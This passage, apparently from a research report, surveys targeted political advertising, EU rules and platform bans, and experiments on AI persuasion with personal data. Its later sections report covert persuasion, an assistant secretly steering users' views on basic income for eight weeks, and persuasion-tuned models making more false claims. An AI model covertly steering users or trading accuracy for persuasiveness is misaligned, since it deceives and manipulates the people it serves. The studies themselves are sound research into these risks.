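Larger labels do somewhat better. Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels*, tested 17 labels on 2,424 people, using a Dutch trade union's video ad about the minimum wage. Most of the text labels filled the screen with white letters on black for ten seconds, but most people said they hadn't noticed them. Two labels did better, probably because they had so much text that the researchers spread it over two screens. One told viewers that the union was showing them the ad because of their income, age and gender. A slight majority also noticed a picture of a dial that showed how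 narrowly the union had targeted the ad.

People who noticed a label understood the advertiser's goals better than people who were shown no label, while those who missed it responded much like people who were shown none. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers could randomly assign labels but not whether people noticed them, and attentive viewers may be better at working out an advertiser's goals anyway. *Shielding citizens?*, a separate experiment with 1,331 people, provides stronger evidence, because two of the label designs it tested, based on European and American legislation, increased persuasion knowledge.

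Facebook's explanation of why a user is seeing an ad is even easier to miss than these labels, because it appears only if the user asks for it.

### Warnings that people can't miss

Carrella and colleagues made sure participants noticed the warning by keeping it on top of the ad until they closed it. In the later studies, the warning began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you", and gave psychological microtargeting as the reason.

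The ads, shown without images or the advertiser's name, came from a pool of 1,552 political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. The researchers chose participants who scored either high or low on openness to experience, and used a language model to predict which ads would appeal to each type. Each participant rated five ads that did not match their personality, five that matched it, and five that matched it and carried the warning. The table shows the results on a five-point persuasiveness scale. The last column shows the share of the original advantage that remained after the warning.

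| Study | Participants | Advantage of matched ads | Reduction from the warning | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 88% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 78% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 63% |

Only the reduction in study 2b was statistically distinguishable from zero, and then barely. Carrella and colleagues regard all three reductions as practically zero because they fall within 0.126 points of it. But that margin is wide for effects this small, since it would cover most of the advantage that the warning was meant to remove. The data from study 2b are compatible with a warning that removed almost three quarters of the advantage. The studies show convincingly that the warning did not eliminate the advantage, but they don't establish whether it reduced it by a useful amount.

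One possible explanation is that participants took the warning as a recommendation, since people may assume that an ad suited to their personality is relevant to them. Participants also knew that their personality scores came from surveys they had filled in themselves. Carrella and colleagues note that people object more when a platform infers such information or tracks them across websites. A warning about data collected in those ways might have had more effect.

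Teaching people to spot targeting is another option. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), completing a short questionnaire about their own personality made people up to 26 percentage points better at identifying ads aimed at them. But Carrella and colleagues point out that the study measured only detection, and people may recognize that an ad is targeted and still find it persuasive.

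People can react badly to some tailoring even when nothing warns them of it. Gahn (2024), in *How Much Tailoring Is too Much?*, asked 3,217 German voters to rate campaign messages that fitted them to varying degrees. They liked moderately tailored messages and disliked highly tailored ones, whether or not the message acknowledged using personal data. Men reacted especially badly to ads tailored to their gender. It is much easier for a reader to notice that an ad addresses him as a man than that its writing style suits open-minded people, so subtle tailoring may provoke little of the backlash that clumsy tailoring does.

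Labels can help people recognise an advertiser's purpose if they notice them, but recognising it doesn't reliably make people resist. This may be rational, since a commuter who learns that he got the motorway ad because he commutes has learned nothing about whether the road would save him twenty minutes. In the Dutch experiment, people did find the ad less credible when a red or orange traffic light gave them a reason to doubt the claim itself, by warning that the ad's content was false or unclear.

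### Getting caught in a contradiction

The commuter would have a better reason for doubt if he learned that the candidate had promised conservationists the opposite. The closest evidence on how he might react comes from experiments by the political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling on candidates who are vague or change their minds.

*The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009) found that vagueness did not repel voters and sometimes attracted them. Voters tended to assume that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them, but they did not assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party. If the motorway candidate said only that she wanted "the right solution for the region", commuters and conservationists in her party might each hear what they hoped for. She could get some of the benefit of contradictory promises from one public statement,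 and journalists who compared her ads would find no contradiction to expose.

Changing position is riskier. In later experiments, Tomz and Van Houweling found that voters held a change of position against a candidate, partly because they took it as a sign of poor character. A candidate who makes opposite promises at the same time would probably do at least as badly, because she can't say that she learned something in between. But this is an inference from a different kind of inconsistency, and loyal supporters might forgive her.

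Even a heavy penalty deters a candidate only if enough voters hear about the contradiction. Suppose the motorway candidate gains 4 points in each group by promising it what it wants, as in the earlier example, but instead loses 12 points among voters who learn of both promises. She still comes out ahead unless at least a quarter of voters find out. If only one voter in fifty found out, the penalty would have to be far larger to deter her.

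### When a chatbot did the tailoring

Research on AI labels comes closer to the case of a chatbot than the other evidence in this section. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The messages changed people's views by almost 10 points. Labelling them as written by AI or by a human expert did not change how persuasive they were, although most participants believed the labels.

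Participants in that experiment learned who had written a message. Telling users that a chatbot tailored its answer to them is a different kind of disclosure, and none of the studies described here tested it, so they can't show how users would respond.

Users might well object less than voters do. They chose to ask the chatbot, and many gave it their personal details themselves. Persuasion knowledge may also help them less, because a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious candidate to promote and so no obvious purpose for them to recognise. A notice that an answer "takes your interests into account" could even sound like a selling point, as Carrella and colleagues suspect their warning did.

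A more informative experiment would show a commuter the answer the same chatbot gave a conservationist. If the answers contradicted each other, the commuter would have a reason to doubt the claim as well as the chatbot's motives.

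## What regulators and platforms did about targeted political ads

Voters mostly don't punish campaigns for targeting them, so any restraint has to come largely from regulators and platforms. Since 2018 they have restricted the personal data that campaigns may use, removed targeting options, published ads for anyone to inspect and, in some cases, stopped selling political ads. Most of these measures would still let the motorway candidate promise commuters the road and promise conservationists that it won't be built.

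### Cambridge Analytica

Many of the measures followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in 2018. Four years earlier, Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had run a personality quiz through a Facebook app. About 300,000 people used the app, which collected their data and that of their Facebook friends, unless those friends had blocked such sharing. Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people.

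Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), described what happened to the data in its final letter to Parliament. Kogan used the pages people had liked to estimate their personality traits, and his company sold the results for about 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica. The firm matched these results by name, date of birth and location to the voter files and consumer records it already held. Its software then scored people for party leaning and other traits, and grouped similar people so that campaigns could aim ads at them.

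Apart from the personality estimates, this was much like what other American campaigns did, and most of the software was free and widely used. The firm advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The most detailed dataset it found evidence of had about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, and the personality data came to 10 data points on each of 30 million. The ICO also thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data the firm had not used to build its models, and some of the firm's staff doubted the predictions too.

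The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data had been used in advertising for the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine which data, if any, the firm had used in any particular part of a campaign. It was therefore impossible to work out whether the data had changed any votes, and nobody has shown that they did. The ICO also concluded that Kogan's data could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum, because the data he gave the firm were about American voters.

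Facebook paid a £500,000 fine in Britain. The ICO also prosecuted Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL Elections, which was fined £18,000 for failing to comply with an enforcement notice. Its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running a company for seven years. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in December 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had used deception to harvest data from tens of millions of Facebook users, according to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019). The firm did not contest the case. Nix and Kogan had already settled with the FTC, which required them to destroy the data and the algorithms built on it. Facebook had agreed that July to pay $5 billion, as Firstpost's *Cambridge Analytica deceived Facebook users about data collection* (2019) reports.

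These penalties concerned the handling of personal data. They would have been the same if Cambridge Analytica had sent every voter an identical ad.

### Limits on data and targeting options

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), specially protects data about political opinions, and noyb argues that parties have no legal basis for using such data in advertising. In March 2023, it filed complaints against six German parties, from the Left to the AfD, that had used Facebook's guesses about people's politics to target ads. Berlin's data protection authority then opened an investigation into a seventh, the FDP. The authorities had still not decided any of the complaints on the eve of the February 2025 federal election. By then, according to noyb, some parties had switched to proxies, such as an interest in bands popular on the right.

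In 2023, the European Commission ran ads on X, formerly Twitter, to promote a proposed law, and targeted them by users' political and religious interests. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, reprimanded the Commission in December 2024, about a year after the privacy group noyb complained about the ads.

noyb counts contradictory promises among the main dangers of microtargeting, but protecting data about political opinions would not prevent them. The FDP could have shown its two climate ads to different age groups without using data about anyone's politics.

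Platforms have also removed targeting options on their own initiative. In late 2019 Google limited the targeting of election ads to age, gender and general location, according to *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025). In January 2022 Meta removed options that referred to sensitive subjects such as religion, ethnicity and political affiliation. Advertisers could still use proxies, as the German parties did in 2025, and make different claims to people in different places. Future Coalition PAC bought its Michigan ads about Kamala Harris's support for Israel on Google's YouTube almost five years after Google introduced its limits.

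Restrictions on very narrow targeting also affect less advertising than the microtargeting debate might suggest. In the median election, ads with three or more targeting criteria accounted for only about 7% of spending on Meta's platforms, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), by a researcher who has studied targeting in 113 elections.

### Archives and voluntary bans

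Of these remedies, only ad archives let outsiders compare what a sender told different audiences. They also make large studies possible. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) used Meta's archive to examine more than 110,000 ads that 968 candidates and 453 parties ran during the 2024 European elections. EDMO's *A Cross-Country Analysis of Electoral Advertising on Meta and Google* (2025) compared spending and targeting in 15 countries during the same elections.

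But a company can delete an archive that it keeps voluntarily. Google removed seven years of European political ads when it stopped selling them in the EU, according to AlgoSoc, so nobody can use its archive to check what a European party told different groups in 2021. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep public archives of all their ads, including commercial ones. The EU is still discussing how well these archives should work. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked researchers, journalists and the platforms for advice on guidelines.

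Platforms can also refuse to sell political ads. Twitter stopped selling them worldwide in late 2019, having already done so in France because of French election law. It reversed the ban in 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought the company. A ban stops contradictory paid messages along with all other paid political messages, but a voluntary ban lasts only as long as the owner wants it to. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* points out that a ban may also miss ads that take the same side as a party or candidate without naming one. ExxonMobil's political ads to liberals and conservatives named no candidate.

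### The EU's regulation on political ads

The most ambitious law in this area is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers ads by or for politicians and parties, unless the message is purely private or commercial. It also covers ads by anyone else that are "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, or a legislative or regulatory process. A construction company's ad for the motorway could therefore count as political if the regional parliament is about to vote on it.

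Advertising in this sense normally involves payment. A candidate's unpaid post on Facebook therefore needs no label, unless a third party paid the candidate to publish it. Journalism and opinions expressed in a personal capacity are exempt.

The Regulation restricts targeting more tightly than the GDPR does. Advertisers and platforms may use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not profile people using sensitive data, such as data revealing political opinions or ethnic origin (European Commission, 2025). The same limits apply to the software that decides who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues had shown that this software can divide audiences by party even when the advertiser hasn't asked for it.

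Sponsors from outside the EU generally may not buy political ads in the three months before an election. This could stop some foreign interference, but a domestic party could still make contradictory claims to different audiences.

Every political ad needs a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor, and shows whether the ad was targeted and where to find a longer transparency notice. The notice gives the cost of the ad and of the whole campaign, the source of the money, the dates, any related election, and details of any targeting. Publishers must keep the notice for seven years after the ad last ran, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

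A transparency notice can reveal little about an ad's claims. The online magazine Social Europe published one for ads by the Socialists and Democrats, a group in the European Parliament. According to the *Transparency Notice*, the campaign cost €14,800, was paid for with public funds from within the EU, and ran for eight months of 2026 without targeting. It consisted of "varying advertising boxes" and newsletter items. The notice does not reproduce any of them, so nobody could use it to check whether they conflicted with each other.

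A central European repository could help much more. It is meant to hold every online political ad shown in the EU for seven years after the ad last ran, in a standard format that software can search. Journalists could then compare a party's ads across platforms and countries. The Commission has so far opened only a pilot, on 12 October 2026, a year after the Regulation took full effect. Use of the pilot is voluntary, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

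The Regulation does not govern the content of political ads. The motorway candidate could make both of her contradictory promises and still comply if each ad carried the right label and notice and she respected the limits on targeting.

### Google and Meta leave the market

Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before the Regulation took full effect. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and finished withdrawing in September 2025, and Meta stopped on 6 October. Meta called the requirements "unworkable" and complained of legal uncertainty in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Google gave similar reasons and added that no reliable database listed all the votes held in the 27 member states, according to Pulse Z. Politicians can still post on both companies' platforms for free.

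The elections held since then show roughly what happens when the two largest sellers of targeted political ads leave a market. The effect of their leaving can't be cleanly separated from other influences, because the Regulation took effect at the same time and each election had its own issues and candidates.

Most paid political ads did disappear from Google's and Meta's platforms. Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, had spent more on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 European elections than any other party in the EU. Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues found in *The Houdini Ads* (2025) that by December 2025 most of Hungary's major political advertisers either had no active ads or ran far less political ones. Who Targets Me reported in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that all parties had effectively no paid reach online in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt,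 which voted in September 2026. A few hundred ads that mentioned parties still got past Meta, but few came from official campaigns and hardly anyone saw them.

Meta's ban was less effective elsewhere. Dutch News' *Meta’s own ban on political advertising “is not working”* reports that University of Amsterdam researchers checked about 7,000 paid ads before the Dutch local elections of March 2026 and found that parties or candidates had placed more than 500 of them. Fourteen Fidesz candidates placed 181 ads in January 2026, and Meta classified only 19 as political, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*. Politicians' ads were still running in Ireland in September, according to The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026).

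Researchers in Cyprus searched for ads that named candidates or parties in the parliamentary election of May 2026. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that they found at least 2,457 on Meta's platforms and 887 on TikTok, which has banned political ads worldwide since 2019. On Google they found only one advertiser breaking the rules, with 15 ads, and they attribute the difference to Google's checks on advertisers' identities. Meta seems to judge each ad's content separately, and it let one candidate keep advertising after 19 violations.

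Researchers in Hungary reported 15 ads to Google that were almost identical to ones Meta had removed, and Google took down none of them, according to Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026). Meta removed ads more often, but advertisers could post them again. A page called Kutyakalandok placed 121 ads for five AI-generated videos in the 50 days up to 10 April 2026. When one of its ads ended, the page nearly always launched a copy on the same day or the next.

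Some advertisers also kept targeting. Hunyadi and colleagues found that the National Resistance Movement, a group organised by Hungary's government, ran one video in 30 versions that differed only in their target audience. Meta later classified 21 as political and nine as non-political. The group targeted people without tailoring its message, but a system that classifies identical copies of a video differently is unlikely to detect when two ads contradict each other.

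Researchers could count these ads because the platforms still publish archives of their other ads, but those archives are less informative. Meta discloses spending only for ads it has classified as political, so an advertiser whose political ad it misses also avoids revealing what the ad cost.

### What parties did instead

The Regulation was supposed to make campaigns more transparent, but the disclosures so far have been incomplete. AlgoSoc's researcher examined advertisers' disclosures for 65 campaigns in the Dutch general election of October 2025 and found that only 43 named the media used. The largest campaign, by the party D66, cost €2.4 million, and its disclosure named none. Most disclosures also left out the campaign's text, images and videos, which are needed to compare a party's claims.

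National authorities have been slow to enforce the Regulation. In January 2026, three months before its election, Hungary had neither named an authority to enforce it nor set penalties, according to the civil liberties group Liberties. Germany had not passed its implementing law by September, though three of its states were about to vote.

Campaigners in those states told Dachwitz (2026) that they spent the money on more events, better online content, and ads in regional newspapers instead. For *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, he interviewed people from the main parties except the AfD, which he did not ask. Parties in Saxony-Anhalt put up about 40,000 more posters than at the previous election, and new parties explain only part of the increase.

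More posters may restrain contradictory promises better than any of the data rules. Everyone who passes a poster sees the same text, so a candidate who promises the motorway on one also promises it to conservationists. Farrell and Gibbons' model describes the same effect for a speaker who has to address both groups at once. A Green campaigner in Berlin told Dachwitz that people on the right have to see the left's posters and vice versa, whereas online some people never come across his party. A party could still put different posters in different towns, but its opponents would find them easily.

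Other replacements are harder to check. Parties can pay influencers to spread their messages, and under the Regulation these posts do not have to appear in the repository, according to Liberties. In Hungary, Fidesz set up a "Fight Club" of nearly 50,000 supporters to share and comment on its posts, partly to make up for the lost ads. This only partly succeeded, perhaps because posts reach far fewer people without advertising. The most popular video that Hungary's National Resistance Movement advertised had 28 million views, while one that it did not advertise had 28,000.

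Anyone who looks can find an unpaid post on a party's public page, but the platform's software still determines who sees it in their feed. No political ad archive collects these posts or shows who saw them.

### Did small parties lose out?

Small parties and local candidates have some reason to miss targeted ads. A candidate for a single constituency wastes money on ads shown to the whole state. Several German campaigners told Dachwitz they missed targeting by area. AlgoSoc's researcher makes a similar argument about parties for pensioners, animal rights and particular regions, which used targeting to find the few voters likely to support them.

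The larger parties lost more in absolute terms because they had bought most of the ads. In eight of the ten EU countries studied, parties of the centre-left and centre-right accounted for at least half the spending on Meta. Who Targets Me argues that the withdrawal therefore helped the far right. German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for 2.75% of this, and the Greens spent around ten times as much as the AfD. The AfD relied more on unpaid posts, which spread further when they provoke strong emotions.

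This shows which parties lost a tool they had used, but nobody has measured whether the loss changed any election results. Allcott and colleagues detected no effect when they removed political ads from Americans' feeds, so there is reason to doubt that the loss changed much. Ads may matter more in a state election, where voters know less about the candidates, so a small effect on the AfD's result is possible.

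### A message with no sponsor

Ad archives are useful because an ad has a fixed text and a sponsor who pays to distribute it. A chatbot's answer usually has neither. If nobody paid for the answer and its makers did not design it to influence a vote, it is probably not political advertising under Regulation 2024/900, even if it flatters the user's opinion. It would then need no label or notice and would not go into the EU's repository of online political ads.

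A chatbot that a party built to win votes would be closer to the law's definition. The Regulation's targeting rules also cover political messages that an organisation produces and spreads in-house, but its transparency rules do not. The party might therefore need a voter's consent to tailor answers using personal data, but might not have to publish those answers. Publishing them would be harder than publishing ads, because people tell chatbots about their jobs, health and religion, and an archive of the answers could expose this information.

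## Experiments in which AI systems persuade with personal data

Since 2023 researchers have been measuring how much personal data helps a language model persuade people. They give the model facts about some participants, such as their age, party or personality, and withhold such facts about the others. In most of these experiments the personal data made little difference, although the model often persuaded people well without it.

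### Messages written for one reader

One of the first large experiments used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words for a position on one of four issues. Most participants read an argument tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics. Others read an argument tailored to characteristics they did not have, or a generic argument written without personal data. A control group read nothing. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of argument raised support for the position compared with the control group.

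| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored arguments were slightly less persuasive than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The generic arguments were clearly better on China and NATO. GPT-4 was no more persuasive when given nine characteristics than when given one.

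Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest case for a position may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or written for a stereotype. If it is told only that a reader is a religious Democrat over 60, it may write for the average member of that group, who could be quite unlike the reader.

Two other studies from 2024 found gains from matching messages to personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT and an older model, GPT-3, wrote product ads, health messages and political appeals for seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts. The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the ad for extraverts. Ads matched to openness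 and conscientiousness showed the same pattern, but ads matched to agreeableness did not.

The other study, by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), is the source of the estimate that personality matching gains 2,490 people in 100,000. With real Facebook ads, each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader's openness and the ad's style lowered the ad's persuasiveness rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points out of five. The same mismatch lowered the rating by only 0.03 points when ChatGPT had rewritten the ads for open or less open people, and the effect was indistinguishable from zero with GPT-3's versions.

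The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. The iPhone experiment and Simchon and colleagues' studies compared messages that suited the reader with messages that suited somebody else. On NATO, GPT-4's arguments fitted to the reader also beat wrongly fitted ones, by almost 5 points, but they were nearly 3 points behind the generic argument, which is what a campaign without personal data would use. The personality studies also relied mostly on ratings of the messages, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for the position.

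Teeny and Matz objected in a letter that GPT-4 had barely personalised its arguments in the larger experiment, and that simple demographic facts reveal less than a psychological profile does. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that the personalisation had been slight and that other methods might work better. But they pointed out that campaigns commonly have voters' age, sex and party and rarely have their psychological profiles.

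These studies tested single messages from models now several generations old. Later experiments mostly use conversations, in which a model can respond to what a person says.

### Debates and short conversations

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended an assigned side for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some of the GPT-4 and human opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

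GPT-4 with these facts was the most persuasive opponent. People who debated it had 81% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without such facts. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.36 points, or 9% of the scale's range.

That comparison changes two things, because the opponent is an AI and also has personal data. GPT-4 without the data had 22% higher odds than a human, a difference that could be chance. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives about 1.49, so GPT-4's odds were roughly 49% higher with the data than without it. But each of the two GPT-4 groups had only 150 participants, and the results are compatible with anything from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The article originally described this difference as statistically significant. An *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) published in September attributes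 that description to a calculation error and reports that the difference is not significant. The experiment suggests that personal data might help GPT-4 in a debate but doesn't establish it. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* describes two experiments from May 2024 that allow a cleaner comparison. In the first, about 1,860 Americans discussed immigration, and in the second, about 1,820 discussed what teachers may say about politics. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's view, using a generic message, a message tailored to the participant's survey answers, or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation.

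Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for rose by a similar amount. Customised messages moved attitudes about as much as generic ones, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. The researchers measured these effects straight after the exchange and didn't test how long they lasted.

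Conversations were no more persuasive than single messages in these experiments, whereas a much larger British study found that they were. The difference may be due to length, since participants here spent at most a few minutes with GPT-4, while the British conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

### Personal data beside other ways to persuade

The British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covers 76,977 adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

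Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models personal data about some participants. The data always included the person's own explanation of their view, and sometimes also their age, education, ideology and party. The researchers tried three ways of using it, two of which involved extra training. Conversations without personal data moved people by 8.5 points on average. Personal data added 0.43 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and no method added more than 1 point. The table compares this effect with the effects of other changes the researchers tested.

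| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Having the model concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training an open model specifically to persuade | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |

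The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. A routine update can therefore change a chatbot's persuasiveness far more than giving it personal data about the user does, even if the developer isn't trying to make it more persuasive.

Personal data increased the AI systems' persuasive effect by about 5%, compared with up to 70% for the human-made ads that Tappin and colleagues tested. One difference is that their system used experimental results showing which ad worked on whom, whereas a chatbot given only a user's age has no such results to use. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the British methods also learned from records of which replies had changed which people's minds.

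The chatbot's comparison group probably matters more. An ad made without personal data is the same for everybody, but a chatbot without it still responds to what each user says. If a commuter says in her second message that she spends two hours a day in traffic, the chatbot can start talking about journey times. Withholding personal data therefore removes only what the user wouldn't have revealed in the conversation.

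Connecting an issue with the audience's moral values also had disappointing results, since models that tried this were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. The political appeals for climate action in the study by Matz and colleagues had used a similar idea.

One month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change. These figures cover the whole effect of the conversation. An extra 0.43 points would have been very hard to detect a month later.

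### More persuasive and less accurate

In tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested.

The researchers had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the persuading models. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy dropped when the persuading models concentrated on facts. Claims by the later version of GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time when it concentrated on facts and 78% of the time otherwise. Training open models to persuade also made them slightly less accurate.

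The researchers also looked separately at conversations where the combination of model, training and approach was likely to be most persuasive. In these, people moved by 15.9 points on average, and those who had disagreed at the start moved by 26.5 points. The models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

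The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers had one model use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims did not detectably increase persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. A model asked for many facts may run out of ones it can state accurately. If so, a model that can state more facts accurately might be as persuasive with fewer errors, and the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy could weaken as models improve. But GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5 despite being much larger and newer, so this improvement can't be counted on.

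A reader can't tell from the conversation which kind of model she is using, because a false statistic looks like a true one. She is most at risk on subjects where she can't check the claim against her own experience.

### Voters in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, applied the method to the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned voters to a short conversation with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

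In the United States, people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump one. The pro-Trump chatbot gave Trump a 2.2-point advantage. In Canada, the advantages were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. In a follow-up more than a month later, Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained.

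In Canada, chatbots that avoided facts were much less persuasive. The share of participants who said they would vote for Poilievre rose 7.2 points after they talked to the chatbot that supported him, but only 2.5 points if it avoided facts and evidence.

In the Polish experiment, the effect on vote choice did not differ significantly between chatbots that personalised their arguments and chatbots that did not. But the experiment could easily have missed a gain from personalisation as small as the one in Britain. Polskie Radio reports just over 2,100 participants, and the researchers divided them between two candidates and four versions of the chatbot. The 9.5-point effect has a margin of error of about 5 points.

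Personalisation seemed to matter for turnout in one group. The personalised chatbot made Trzaskowski's supporters 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote, and this effect disappeared without personalisation. But it also disappeared when the chatbot avoided specifics, and Nawrocki's supporters showed no such benefit from personalisation. With this many comparisons, the one result could be due to chance.

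As in the British study, some of what the chatbots said was false. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because models contain more information about some subjects than others. Two voters who talk to chatbots for opposing candidates may therefore receive different amounts of false information, even if both chatbots have the same instructions.

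People also don't always do what they say they will. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, in experiments that included a petition. It cautions that findings about attitudes may not apply well to behaviour, so a technique that has no added effect on one could still affect the other.

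### Weeks with the same assistant

A real chatbot may collect information about a user for months and return to a subject many times. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest test so far. The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in three American states. Participants who already used another chatbot could import its summary of their preferences. Everyone used the assistant for four weeks before the experiment began.

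Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each user's view.

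Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on basic income, the covert persuasion would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by about 21.

The covert assistant's main obstacle was finding opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, the subject had come up with only a third of the users in the covert group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.057 standard deviations for them, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert assistant mentioned basic income only in passing, so it had little chance to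 make a case.

Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert mentions were weeks old when their effect was measured. If the open conversation's effect had faded to 40% of its initial size after a month, as in the British study, it would have been about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect.

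This experiment doesn't isolate the value of personal data, because people in every group could bring their preferences with them. It shows that familiarity and a stored profile were not enough to make passing remarks persuasive. The assistant could change minds when people were already discussing the subject with it. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. When it presented social media favourably, attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

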